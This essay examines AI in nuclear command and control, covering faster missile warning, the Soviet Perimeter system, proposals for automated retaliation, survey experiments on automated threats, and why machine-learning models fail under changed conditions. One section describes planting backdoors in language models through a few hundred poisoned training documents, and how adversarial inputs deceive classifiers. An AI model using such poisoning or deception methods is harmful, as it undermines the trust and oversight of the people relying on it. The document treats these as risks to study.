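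A Pentagon project announced in September 2026 illustrates this pull towards speed. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked for software that would combine satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports on space and missile threats. The unit wanted results within five seconds of the software receiving the data, preferably within two. The alerts would feed “analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows”, according to Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*.

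The project concerns missile and space defence, where firing an interceptor at nothing is far less serious than launching a nuclear missile by mistake. Still, results within five seconds could add to the pressure to drop slower human steps, such as the three-minute assessment. Rivals can also use up the time that AI saves. Correll himself warned in Tampa that adversaries could use frontier AI to support targeting in ways that “compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks”, as Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) reports.

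Extra time does not necessarily bring extra evidence. Ground radars would still not confirm the attack until minute 10 at the earliest. A president first briefed at minute 8 instead of minute 10 would have two more minutes to reach advisers, but only satellite data during that time.

Higgins replies that governments should use AI to support decisions without necessarily speeding them up. Leaders should always be able to check the AI's conclusions against independent sources, and the warning system should still work without it. He also suggests using several models trained on different data, so that one bad dataset would not affect them all. This would help with many errors, but none of the models would have data from a real nuclear attack.

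A command could also protect the saved time in its written procedures. For example, it could keep the first report at minute four and give the warning teams the extra two minutes to examine the original data. Commanders would have to decide to do this, since the software would not guarantee it.

Spotting signs of change earlier, as Correll hopes to do, could bring much larger gains, because leaders might have days instead of minutes. The Soviet Union tried something similar with VRYAN, a computer program that compared Soviet and American strength and was supposed to show Soviet leaders when they needed to strike first. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched their leaders' fears. The program's results reinforced those fears, which peaked during a NATO exercise in 1983.

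Modern software can process far more data, but it has the same difficulty judging intentions, because a state preparing to attack may look much like one that expects to be attacked. Horowitz and colleagues reply that better monitoring could also reassure leaders that no attack is coming and make a surprise attack harder. This is plausible if analysts look as hard for reassuring evidence as for alarming evidence, which the Soviet officers did not do.

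### How rivals might react to better tracking

Earlier warning also creates a risk for the state under observation. Analysts watch for mobile missile launchers leaving their bases as an early sign of an attack, but the analysts' own commanders could use the same information to destroy the launchers. Lin has a similar concern about submarines, which can retaliate after a first strike because they are hard to find. If AI and better sensors made them easier to find, the state that owns them might lose confidence that it could retaliate, and an enemy might be more tempted to strike first.

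In the formula, better tracking increases the rival's loss from missing an attack, which lowers its threshold for an alarm. An American system that improved U.S. warning could therefore make Russia or China more likely to act on a false warning of an American attack.

Horowitz and colleagues reply that an attacker must do much more than find an arsenal once to destroy it. The attacker has to track every target until a weapon arrives, all at about the same time. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of tracking each of 20 launchers, and the chances are independent. The probability of tracking all 20 is then 0.9^20, or about 12%. In practice the chances may not be independent, since a method that works on one launcher will often work on others. The attacker's rival also doesn't know the true probability, and may prepare for the worst long before such an attack is possible.

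A stronger reply is that keeping AI out of NC3 would not solve this problem, because most tracking systems belong to intelligence agencies and conventional forces. Lin doubts states could agree to limit such systems, because nobody could verify the agreement. But a government can choose which uses to pursue first. It can use AI to maintain its own communications, detect intruders and control access to its weapons without learning where a rival's missiles are, so these uses give the rival less reason to fear a first strike.

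## The argument that automatic retaliation deters better

A few American specialists want the option, at least in a severe crisis, of an automated system that could launch nuclear weapons without further human action once someone had switched it on. Almost everyone else in this debate wants a person to make the launch decision. The specialists argue that an enemy is less likely to attack if it is sure of retaliation, and that retaliation is more certain when it doesn't depend on leaders who may be dead, cut off from their forces or unwilling to give the order. The Soviet Union came closest to building such a system.

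### How Perimeter worked

Soviet engineers devised Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, in the 1970s so that a surprise attack on the leadership could not paralyse the rest of the arsenal. Most of what the public knows about it comes from people who worked on it. Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with its designers and operators, and American officials confirmed key details. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, spoke to Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had helped build it. The usual account has five steps:

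1. In a crisis, Soviet leaders switched the system on.
2. Seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions.
3. If the sensors registered an explosion, the system checked for a working link to the General Staff, the top of the military command.
4. If the link was dead, launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, with no need for an order from above.
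5. If the people in the bunker went ahead, command rockets flew over the missile fields and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

If the link was working and 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down, because someone was presumably still alive to order a response. This detail appears in HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a hobbyists' wiki page that repeats Thompson's description.

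The Soviet military rehearsed the launch on 13 November 1984. The General Staff activated a radio station near Moscow from a simulated war room in Leningrad, and the station sent the order to a command rocket at a test site. The rocket relayed the order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, and the missile flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked the two launches, which came 40 minutes apart and looked like an unremarkable test.

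The accounts agree that people remained in the chain but disagree about what they did. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a single man in a bunker with a launch button, while Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes three duty officers. Blair describes a team with much less discretion, in which a few people carried out mechanical procedures, the equipment formed the launch order by itself, and the missiles fired without any action by their local crews. Someone who only performed mechanical steps would not be deciding whether to launch, as an officer who could refuse would be. Russia's recent statement that people have "a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs fits the accounts of bunker officers much better than it fits Blair's.

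Perimeter's present state is also uncertain. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was modernising the system and keeping it on alert. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, cite an interview in which Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, said the system had been improved and was functioning. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Vladimir Putin told officials in November 2020 to keep upgrading nuclear command and control, but that instruction may not have covered Perimeter. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, say only that it may still be active in some form.

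Perimeter may have made Soviet leaders more patient. A leader who is sure the country can retaliate even after a successful attack can wait to see whether a warning is real. One of the sources in Thompson's article, as quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, says the purpose was “to cool down all these hotheads”. Former insiders had reason to describe their work favourably, but the logic is sound as long as the system waits for actual explosions.

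The United States dealt with the same fear by relying on people. According to Blair, American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He traced these arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s and presumed they were still in effect in 1993. These arrangements departed from the rule that only the president may order nuclear use, but a person still had to decide immediately before launch.

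### Lowther and McGiffin's American version

Adam Lowther, a deterrence scholar, and Curtis McGiffin, a retired colonel, begin with what they call attack-time compression. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, and missiles later cut this to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. They also worry about cruise missiles that are hard to detect. If detecting an attack and responding takes longer than the missile's flight, an enemy might hope to destroy the American command system before the president can use it.

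In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin set out four possible solutions to the shrinking time for nuclear decisions. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could adopt a policy of attacking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. It could place its own fast weapons near its rivals to put them under the same pressure and get them to negotiate. Or it could build an AI system that detected an attack, chose among responses the president had already approved, and directed the forces. Lowther and McGiffin said that every option carried significant risk, that AI was “no panacea”, and that their main concern was the shrinking decision time, not which remedy the country chose.

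Lowther and McGiffin made the proposal more specific in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024). By then China was expanding its arsenal, Russia had invaded Ukraine and suspended its participation in New START, and North Korea was building more weapons. Under their plan, a newly elected president would review a range of possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. Staff would enter these choices into the system, which would have two modes.

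In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the option closest to the earlier choice, but the president would still have to give the order. In automatic mode, the system would detect incoming weapons, match the attack to one of the scenarios and authorise the chosen response. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary, hoping the adversary would hold back.

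The two men think this would improve presidential decisions as well as deterrence. They say presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so under the current system a president would have to decide within minutes without ever having practised. A choice made calmly in advance might be better. This is a good argument for exercises and for manual mode, neither of which requires an automatic launch.

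They also say that their design avoids letting AI decide, because the president has already chosen each response. But software, not the president, would judge whether a particular attack was real and which scenario it most resembled, and the launch would depend on both judgements. Automatic mode would therefore break the American promise to keep a human in the loop in all cases when carrying out the president's decisions. It would be easier to reconcile with the Biden–Xi statement, because a defender could argue that the president had kept control of the decision by making it early.

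### Commitment and the threshold for giving in

Lowther and McGiffin mainly want to ensure that the United States would be able to retaliate. Another argument for automation concerns whether a government would be willing to carry out a nuclear threat. Using nuclear weapons against a country that can strike back with its own is close to suicidal, so the other side may not believe the threat.

The American economist Thomas Schelling explained how such a threat could still work. A government can raise the risk of a nuclear war that neither side wants, which he called a threat that leaves something to chance. One of his examples was two mountaineers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge until the other gives in. In the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing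 the steering wheel out of the car. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that handing retaliation to a machine could have the same effect in a nuclear crisis, because the machine would carry out the threat regardless of the consequences unless someone had programmed it to take them into account.

A small change in the target's belief can matter, as a simple calculation shows. Let *p* be the target's estimate of the chance of nuclear use if it resists, *C* the harm it would suffer from nuclear use, and *S* the value of what it would give up by yielding. The target does better to yield when *p* × *C* is greater than *S*, which means when *p* is greater than *S*/*C*.

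Suppose the stake is worth 10 to the target and nuclear use would mean a loss of 1,000. The threshold is 10/1,000, or 1%. If the target puts the chance of nuclear use at 0.5%, the expected nuclear loss from resisting is 5, which is less than the stake, so it resists. If the threatening government raises that estimate to 2% by automating retaliation, the expected loss is 20 and the target yields, even though nuclear war is still very unlikely.

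The result depends on the stake. If the stake were worth 50, the threshold would be 5% and the same change in belief would have no effect. The target can also automate its own threat, and then neither side could back down.

### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz tested part of this argument in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom, recording their hypotheses in advance. The scenario is set in 2030, five years after the end of the war in Ukraine. Russia, still under Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

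The experiments compared two versions of this threat. In one, humans kept control of the weapons. In the other, Putin announced that AI would launch them automatically if Russian early warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version the system was already on.

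Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed Putin's line, and said whether they would support crossing it. Each member of the public read one of the two versions. The researchers had only 117 members of parliament (MPs), so they showed each MP both versions, in random order. The table gives the effect of the automated threat compared with the human-controlled one.

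| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Text said who or what would make the final decision | Yes | No | No |
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
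| Expected chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In the 2023 sample, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. The researchers then removed the sentences saying that a computer, or Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might include a way to override it. With this milder wording, the public still found the automated threat more believable, but there was weaker evidence that it made them back down.

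The MPs' answers are harder to explain because they were more willing to back down from the automated threat even though they found it no more believable. The difference of nine percentage points represents only about ten of the 117 MPs, and on the full seven-point scale it was 0.18 of a point. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates for the automated system, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer, and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought that giving in to such an unprecedented threat would be easier to justify.

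Neither explanation fits the expected-cost formula, in which being unsure whether a risk is 20% or 60% has the same effect as being certain that it is 40%, if 20% and 60% are equally likely. The public's answers don't fit it either. In the 2023 sample, 56% of participants thought nuclear use more likely than not if NATO crossed the line after an explicit threat, but between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it. These supporters may have valued NATO's promise to defend Estonia very highly, or they may not have weighed costs this way at all. The experiments are therefore better evidence that automation can change people's attitudes than that it does so by the mechanism in Schelling's theory.

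Explicit nuclear threats also backfired. All participants had first read a version in which Putin gave NATO a vague warning without mentioning nuclear weapons. According to an earlier draft, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), both the automated and the human-controlled threat made the public see Russia as more threatening than the vague warning did. They also increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. The automated threat did not have significantly larger effects of this kind than the human-controlled one. The drawback specific to automation was that it made the public more afraid of an accident.

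Schwartz and Horowitz present the results as a warning about what other governments might do, and say NATO countries should avoid building automated launch systems.

### The incentive to break a human-only rule

An unverified promise to keep humans in charge is worth little if a state can gain a large advantage by being the only one to automate. The experiments suggest that automation could bring some advantage in coercion, although the effects were modest and many participants did not change their minds. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz argue that most leaders would be unlikely to take a step as extreme as automating nuclear use. They expect the temptation to be greatest for a government that fears losing its leadership in a first strike, worries about a rapid conventional defeat as AI speeds up fighting, or is already losing on the battlefield.

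One proposal is a binding agreement against automated launch, which each country would also write into its own law. Its proponents accept that outsiders would find compliance extremely hard, if not impossible, to verify, but they expect a formal promise to make the consequences of a violation more serious. States could also announce in advance that they would impose sanctions on anyone they caught building an automated launch system.

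Verification may matter less for coercion than for other violations, because a government that wants to frighten its rivals with an automated system has to tell them about it. Other governments could then respond at once to the open violation. But a leader facing defeat may care little about sanctions or reputation, so a rule would probably do more to stop officials from building the system in peacetime than to stop such a leader from switching on an existing one.

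### Accidental launch

The most serious objection is that an automated system could start a war by mistake. RAND treats a false indication of attack in Dead Hand as one of three main ways an inadvertent nuclear conflict could begin. According to War on the Rocks, Stanislav Petrov suspected a malfunction in the Soviet false alarm of 1983 because the computer reported so few missiles and radar had not detected them. A program could check for both signs, but only if its designers had thought to include them.

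The American proposal is more exposed to this danger than Perimeter was. Perimeter required nuclear explosions and the loss of contact with the leadership, so a false missile warning alone would not have met its conditions. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would respond to incoming weapons it had detected, before any had exploded. It would also lose Perimeter's calming effect, because it would launch without waiting for proof of an attack.

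As their main safeguard, Lowther and McGiffin propose having several algorithms of different designs perform each task. The system would pass on an assessment only if all of them agreed. If they disagreed, a person would step in. Lowther and McGiffin compare this to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. The check would catch a mistake made by only one algorithm, but not false data that reached them all, such as the training tape that caused the American false alarm of 1979.

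In *Whither Skynet?*, the weapons analyst Luke O'Brien (2019) says he thinks bad data would be especially common in a crisis, because an adversary has every reason to feed false information to American sensors, and fighting may destroy the sensors and the networks that connect them. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a computer that mastered the board game Go. O'Brien replies that a commander in a war, unlike a Go player, does not always know where the pieces are.

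*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) described the solution in the two men's article as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther complained that critics had turned the article into a straw man. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019), he argues that sceptics expect AI to be perfect but accept that people make mistakes under stress, and that layers of protection have prevented nuclear accidents even though no individual is perfect. He is right that AI should be compared with fallible people. But his argument about layers counts against automatic mode, which removes one of those layers, the president's last chance to doubt the warning.

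Accidents can also weaken the threat. If *a* is the chance of nuclear use even when the target gives in, yielding only lowers the risk from *p* to *a*, so the target should yield only when (*p* − *a*) × *C* is greater than *S*. In the earlier example, *p* was 2%. If *a* is 1.5%, yielding reduces the expected loss by 0.5% of 1,000, or 5, which is less than the stake of 10, so the target is better off resisting.

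In the 2023 sample, automation raised the expected chance of accidental use about as much as it raised the expected chance of use after NATO crossed the line, so the gap between the two hardly changed. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that fear of an accident could still persuade a target to back down. This makes sense if giving in would end the crisis and get the system switched off.

### Secrecy and bluffing

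An automated system cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it. If the Soviet Union meant Perimeter to frighten the United States, keeping it secret defeated that purpose. One reply is that Perimeter still reassured Soviet leaders, who knew about it. Lowther and McGiffin also write that after learning of Perimeter, the United States signalled through its nuclear doctrine that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. If so, Perimeter had some effect on the United States once it was no longer secret.

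Lowther and McGiffin would avoid the problem by telling the adversary that the system was on. But a government could say this without having built anything, and it would be unlikely to share the code to prove its claim. The scenarios in the experiments removed this doubt by stating that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat, so automated threats might have less effect in a real crisis than in the experiments.

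However, a target could yield without being convinced that the system is on. Suppose it will yield if it puts the chance of nuclear use above 1%, and it thinks the system would certainly fire if on, but that the chance of nuclear use is 0.5% if the system is off. It should then yield once it believes there is slightly more than a 0.5% chance that the system is on. This makes bluffing attractive, because a government could get the benefit without the risk of an accidental launch. Schwartz and Horowitz expect bluffs to lose their effect if others expose them, and think intelligence, a public test or a leader's public statements could make a claim more believable.

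### Submarines and other ways to survive an attack

O'Brien also disputes that the American system addresses a real problem. He says Russia's Avangard hypersonic glider is slower over a long flight than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it would give leaders more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo could hit coastal cities but not Strategic Command's inland headquarters in Nebraska, and cruise missiles have threatened Washington for decades. In his view, Russia developed the new weapons mainly to get past American missile defences. Lowther disagrees and thinks the command system might not survive a combination of these weapons, cyberattacks and electromagnetic pulses.

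If O'Brien is wrong about the threat, the United States could still protect its ability to retaliate without automating the decision. He suggests mobile command posts, backup communications and an Air Force One that can refuel in flight. Missile submarines could also carry a letter of last resort, a leader's sealed instructions to the commander in case the government is destroyed. The leader would still be deciding in advance, but a person would open the letter and could first try to find out whether the country had really been attacked.

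Lowther and McGiffin included stronger second-strike forces, which can survive an attack and retaliate, among their options, but objected that relying on them would mean accepting many American deaths, and possibly the loss of the country's leaders, before responding. But an automatic launch would not stop missiles already in flight either. Its advantage would have to come from deterring the attack, and submarines that an enemy cannot find already provide a strong deterrent.

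This alternative depends on submarines staying hidden, but better sensors and AI could make them easier to find. A ChinaTalk discussion with former officials included the argument that Russia needs an automated chain of command but the United States does not. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise expect automation to appeal most to states that fear a strike on their leaders, and recommend stronger second-strike forces to reduce that fear.

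Submarines ensure that a government can retaliate, but they don't convince others that it would start a nuclear war. In the Estonia scenario, Russia's weapons are not in danger, and Putin wants NATO to believe that he would use them over a small country's territory. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore expect better second-strike forces to reduce the temptation to automate for defence, but they are less confident that this would work for governments that want to use automation for coercion.

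## Why machine learning fails when conditions change

Faster warning and automatic retaliation would depend on software that works in a nuclear crisis, when the data may least resemble what its engineers collected. A model is brittle if it does well in tests but fails sharply when conditions change. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, add that the change may be one that a person would expect not to matter.

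### Training conditions and real conditions

Statisticians describe the conditions under which a model is trained or used as a probability distribution, which gives the likelihood of each combination of input and correct answer. In missile warning, the input *x* might be a satellite's infrared readings and the answer *y* might be "missile" or "not a missile". Engineers fit the model to examples from one distribution, P, and users then apply it to data from another, Q.

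Engineers usually test a model by training it on some of their examples and checking its accuracy on the rest. Both sets come from P, so the test does not measure the effect of moving from P to Q. A high score shows only that the model works under the conditions in which the engineers gathered their data.

Lohn (2020) points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that testers can check a written rule in advance, but they see how a learned model responds to a new input only once the model is in use.

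Field trials can have the same weakness. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a hypothetical weapon trained on data from many climates, including the tropics, but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. As its developers keep adjusting it to do well there, it may get worse in the tropics. A warning system would face a similar problem, because its developers can test it only in peacetime.

### Three kinds of change

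The training conditions (P) and the new conditions (Q) can differ in the inputs, in how often each answer is correct, or in the relation between inputs and answers. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines each of these differences. It uses lowercase *p* and *q* for the two sets of conditions, and *p*(*y* | *x*) for the probability of an answer *y* given an input *x*.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same (*q*(*x*) ≠ *p*(*x*), while *q*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*)). For example, a new type of missile might burn a different fuel and produce a plume unlike any in the training data. An expert with enough information would still recognise it as a missile, but the model's answer would depend on how it happens to extend patterns from other missiles.

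In prior probability shift, also called label shift, each kind of event looks the same as before but its frequency changes: *q*(*y*) ≠ *p*(*y*), while *q*(*x* | *y*) = *p*(*x* | *y*). *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, when a patient with the same symptoms is more likely to have the disease.

A war would have this effect on missile warning. Suppose one in five launches in the training data was a missile, the rest were space rockets, and missiles are twice as likely as space rockets to produce a certain kind of plume. The odds of a missile are 1 to 4 before considering the plume and 2 to 4 after, which is 33%. In a war where four in five launches are missiles, the same plume should give odds of 8 to 1, or 89%, but the model would still give 33%. Engineers could correct the model's odds with one multiplication if they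 knew the new frequencies, but in the first hours of a crisis they would have to guess them.

In concept shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same, *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*), but the relationship between inputs and labels changes, *q*(*y* | *x*) ≠ *p*(*y* | *x*). The medical survey's example is a hazy pattern in chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. An adversary could cause a similar change with decoys that give off the same infrared signal as a missile. Training on more of the old data would then make the model more certain of the wrong answer.

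Each of these definitions holds something fixed that a real crisis would probably change. An enemy might use new missiles and decoys together, in far greater numbers than in any peacetime test. Engineers would then have little time to work out which change had caused the model's errors.

### A limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model trained on P can do on Q. Leaving aside a term for sampling error, it is:

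error on Q ≤ error on P + ½*d*(P, Q) + *λ*

The distance *d* measures how well models of the chosen type can tell inputs from P and Q apart. To estimate it, engineers mix equal numbers of inputs from P and Q and train a second classifier to distinguish them. If the best such classifier is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, half the distance is 1 − 2*e*. This value is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 1 if it makes no mistakes.

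The last term, *λ*, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of errors on P and Q that any single model of that type could achieve. If *λ* is large, no such model does well under both sets of conditions, so training on P cannot be relied on to produce a good model for Q.

Suppose a warning model is wrong on 1% of examples from P, and *λ* is 2%. If the second classifier is wrong 45% of the time, half the distance is 10% and the error on Q is at most 13%. If it is wrong 25% of the time, the limit rises to 53%. If it separates the two sets perfectly, the limit is 103%, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%. A new missile whose plume differs obviously from every old one would be an example of this last case. The model might still classify the missile correctly, since the formula gives only an upper limit on the error.

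A model can also be unsafe when the distance is small. Suppose half of all readings show a missile-like pattern under both P and Q, but the pattern always comes from missiles under P and from decoys under Q. The inputs look identical, so *d* is zero. Yet every model must get the pattern wrong in one of the two sets, so *λ* is at least 50%.

Calculating *λ* requires knowing the right answers under Q, and estimating *d* requires a sample of inputs from Q. A command could collect such a sample after installing a new sensor, but it cannot collect one from a nuclear war that has not happened. The limit also applies to the average error, so a model could satisfy it and still misread a critical launch.

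Even with a sample, the error bound can be too loose to use. Its sampling term depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that models of a given type can fit whatever their labels. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million inputs from each distribution, that term alone adds about 68 percentage points to the bound at 95% confidence, and modern networks are far more complex. The measured distance between the distributions also depends on the type of model. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) shows two mixed sets of points that a straight-line classifier could not separate but a more flexible one separated fairly well.

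Recent theory has improved the measurement of concept shift. Older definitions compared the right answers for the same input under P and Q, which makes no sense for an input that never occurs under P. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) compares pairs of inputs, one from each distribution. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) chooses the pairs through optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. These measures could help engineers compare an old missile with a new one, but they would still need to know the right answers for the new one.

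### Shortcuts and false confidence

A model can learn any feature that predicts the labels in its training data, even one unrelated to what its designers wanted it to recognise. Researchers call this shortcut learning. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks could identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals.

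A missile classifier could take a similar shortcut. If most of its missile recordings came from a few test ranges, it might rely on the location or background terrain and miss a launch from a submarine. The usual test would not expose this, because the held-back examples come from the same ranges. Testers can look for shortcuts by showing the model the same exhaust plume against different backgrounds, but they first have to suspect which feature the model is relying on.

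Models can also remain confident when they are wrong. Many classifiers convert internal scores into percentages that add up to 100. A model with only the labels "missile" and "not a missile" must divide the full 100 percent between them, even if the input is a faulty reading that resembles neither.

A model can give a higher confidence for an unfamiliar object than for a familiar one. With two labels, a common formula converts a score *s* into a confidence of 1/(1 + *e*^−*s*), where *e* is about 2.718. A typical missile in the training data might score 2, which gives a confidence of 88% that it is a missile. If the score rises with brightness, a light source unlike anything in the training data and much brighter than any missile might score 10, which gives 99.995%.

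A well-calibrated model is right in, for example, 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested many methods of estimating a model's uncertainty. With every method, the estimates got worse as the data moved further from the training conditions. A confidence figure on a warning screen would therefore be least reliable in conditions unlike those in training, when officers would have the most reason to consult it.

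### Deception and poisoned data

Weather and worn sensors change the data by accident, whereas an enemy can look for the changes that do the most damage. Lohn points out that snow won't change how it falls to confuse an algorithm. Adversarial examples are inputs designed to cause errors. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues presented a 3D-printed turtle that people easily recognised but an image classifier labelled a rifle from most angles.

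An attacker might want to hide a real launch or make a harmless event look like one. Deceiving an infrared satellite would be harder than fooling a camera in a laboratory, because the attacker would have to alter a rocket's heat signature or create a false one, probably without access to the model. Attackers could also send false data through a compromised network. Engineers can train a model on known adversarial examples, but Lohn notes that such defences often fail once the adversary changes tactics.

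An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a model by adding training examples that teach it to respond to a trigger, such as a particular phrase or pattern. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests are unlikely to find the problem. Alexandra Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment doesn't show that more sophisticated backdoors are as easy to plant.

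Although classified satellite recordings are harder to reach than public web pages, a command that adapted a commercial language model to summarise intelligence would also inherit whatever was in that model's training data. Inspecting the finished model offers limited protection. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors under a Cold War treaty used neutron measurements to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. They write that methods of examining a neural network's internal workings, by contrast, are not yet mature enough to give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

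### How far performance falls

Lohn thinks the word "brittle" misdescribes AI because it wrongly suggests both that a model is reliable within its limits and that it is useless beyond them. Even under familiar conditions, the best image classifiers of 2020 got more than 1% of images wrong when any of their top five answers could count as correct. Aviation standards allow about one failure in a billion hours for the most critical software. A classifier processing ten images a second would need to be 99.999997% accurate to fail only once in a thousand hours, the highest failure rate those standards specify.

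To study what happens outside familiar conditions, Lohn damaged 1,000 photographs in ten ways, such as blurring, darkening or adding noise, at ten strengths each. He then ran five neural networks on them without retraining. Accuracy often fell gradually, although the pattern depended on both the network and the damage. Many small patches, like falling snow, did more harm than one large patch that covered about as much of the picture.

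Lohn also cited results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system. On clear recordings of people reading newspaper text, it got 3.1% of the words wrong, compared with 5.0% for human transcribers. On speech with real background noise, it got 21.6% wrong, compared with 11.8% for people. He concluded that the system's decline was gradual and comparable in size to the human one. But its error rate rose about sevenfold, while the human rate little more than doubled, so the figures also support the view that people cope better with unfamiliar conditions.

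His results show that not every small change makes a model useless. They are weaker evidence about missile warning, because blurring a photograph of a dog doesn't change the correct answer, but replacing a missile with a decoy does. An average over 1,000 images can also decline smoothly while the model's answer for any one image changes abruptly.

Larger models with broader training data have lost less accuracy when conditions changed. Lohn mentioned early evidence for this from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. A clearer result came in 2021, when Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI tested CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP and an older network both scored 76% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. On sketches of the same kinds of object, the older network's score fell to 25% and CLIP's to 60%.

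CLIP's training data probably included many drawings, so the sketches were more familiar to it. This kind of training helps when the data exist. The internet has many drawings of dogs, but few infrared recordings of missile launches and none of a nuclear attack. A larger model would therefore probably help more with reading documents or photographs than with recognising such an attack.

### How often language models guess

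For a language model, unfamiliar conditions include questions it can't answer. Ideally it would decline to answer them, but many models guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions, which came from authoritative academic and industry sources and covered 42 topics in six fields.

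Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all. It calls this the hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" is plainer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes the current version, which leaves out questions that had become too easy.

Models have improved, though unevenly. When Artificial Analysis introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the guessing rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 59% in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

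Google's models guess much less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon in October, compared with 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The table combines these figures with the firm's accuracy scores and its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Entries marked “about” and the last two columns are calculated from those scores, and the last column leaves out partial answers.

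| Model | Correct | Guessing rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% |

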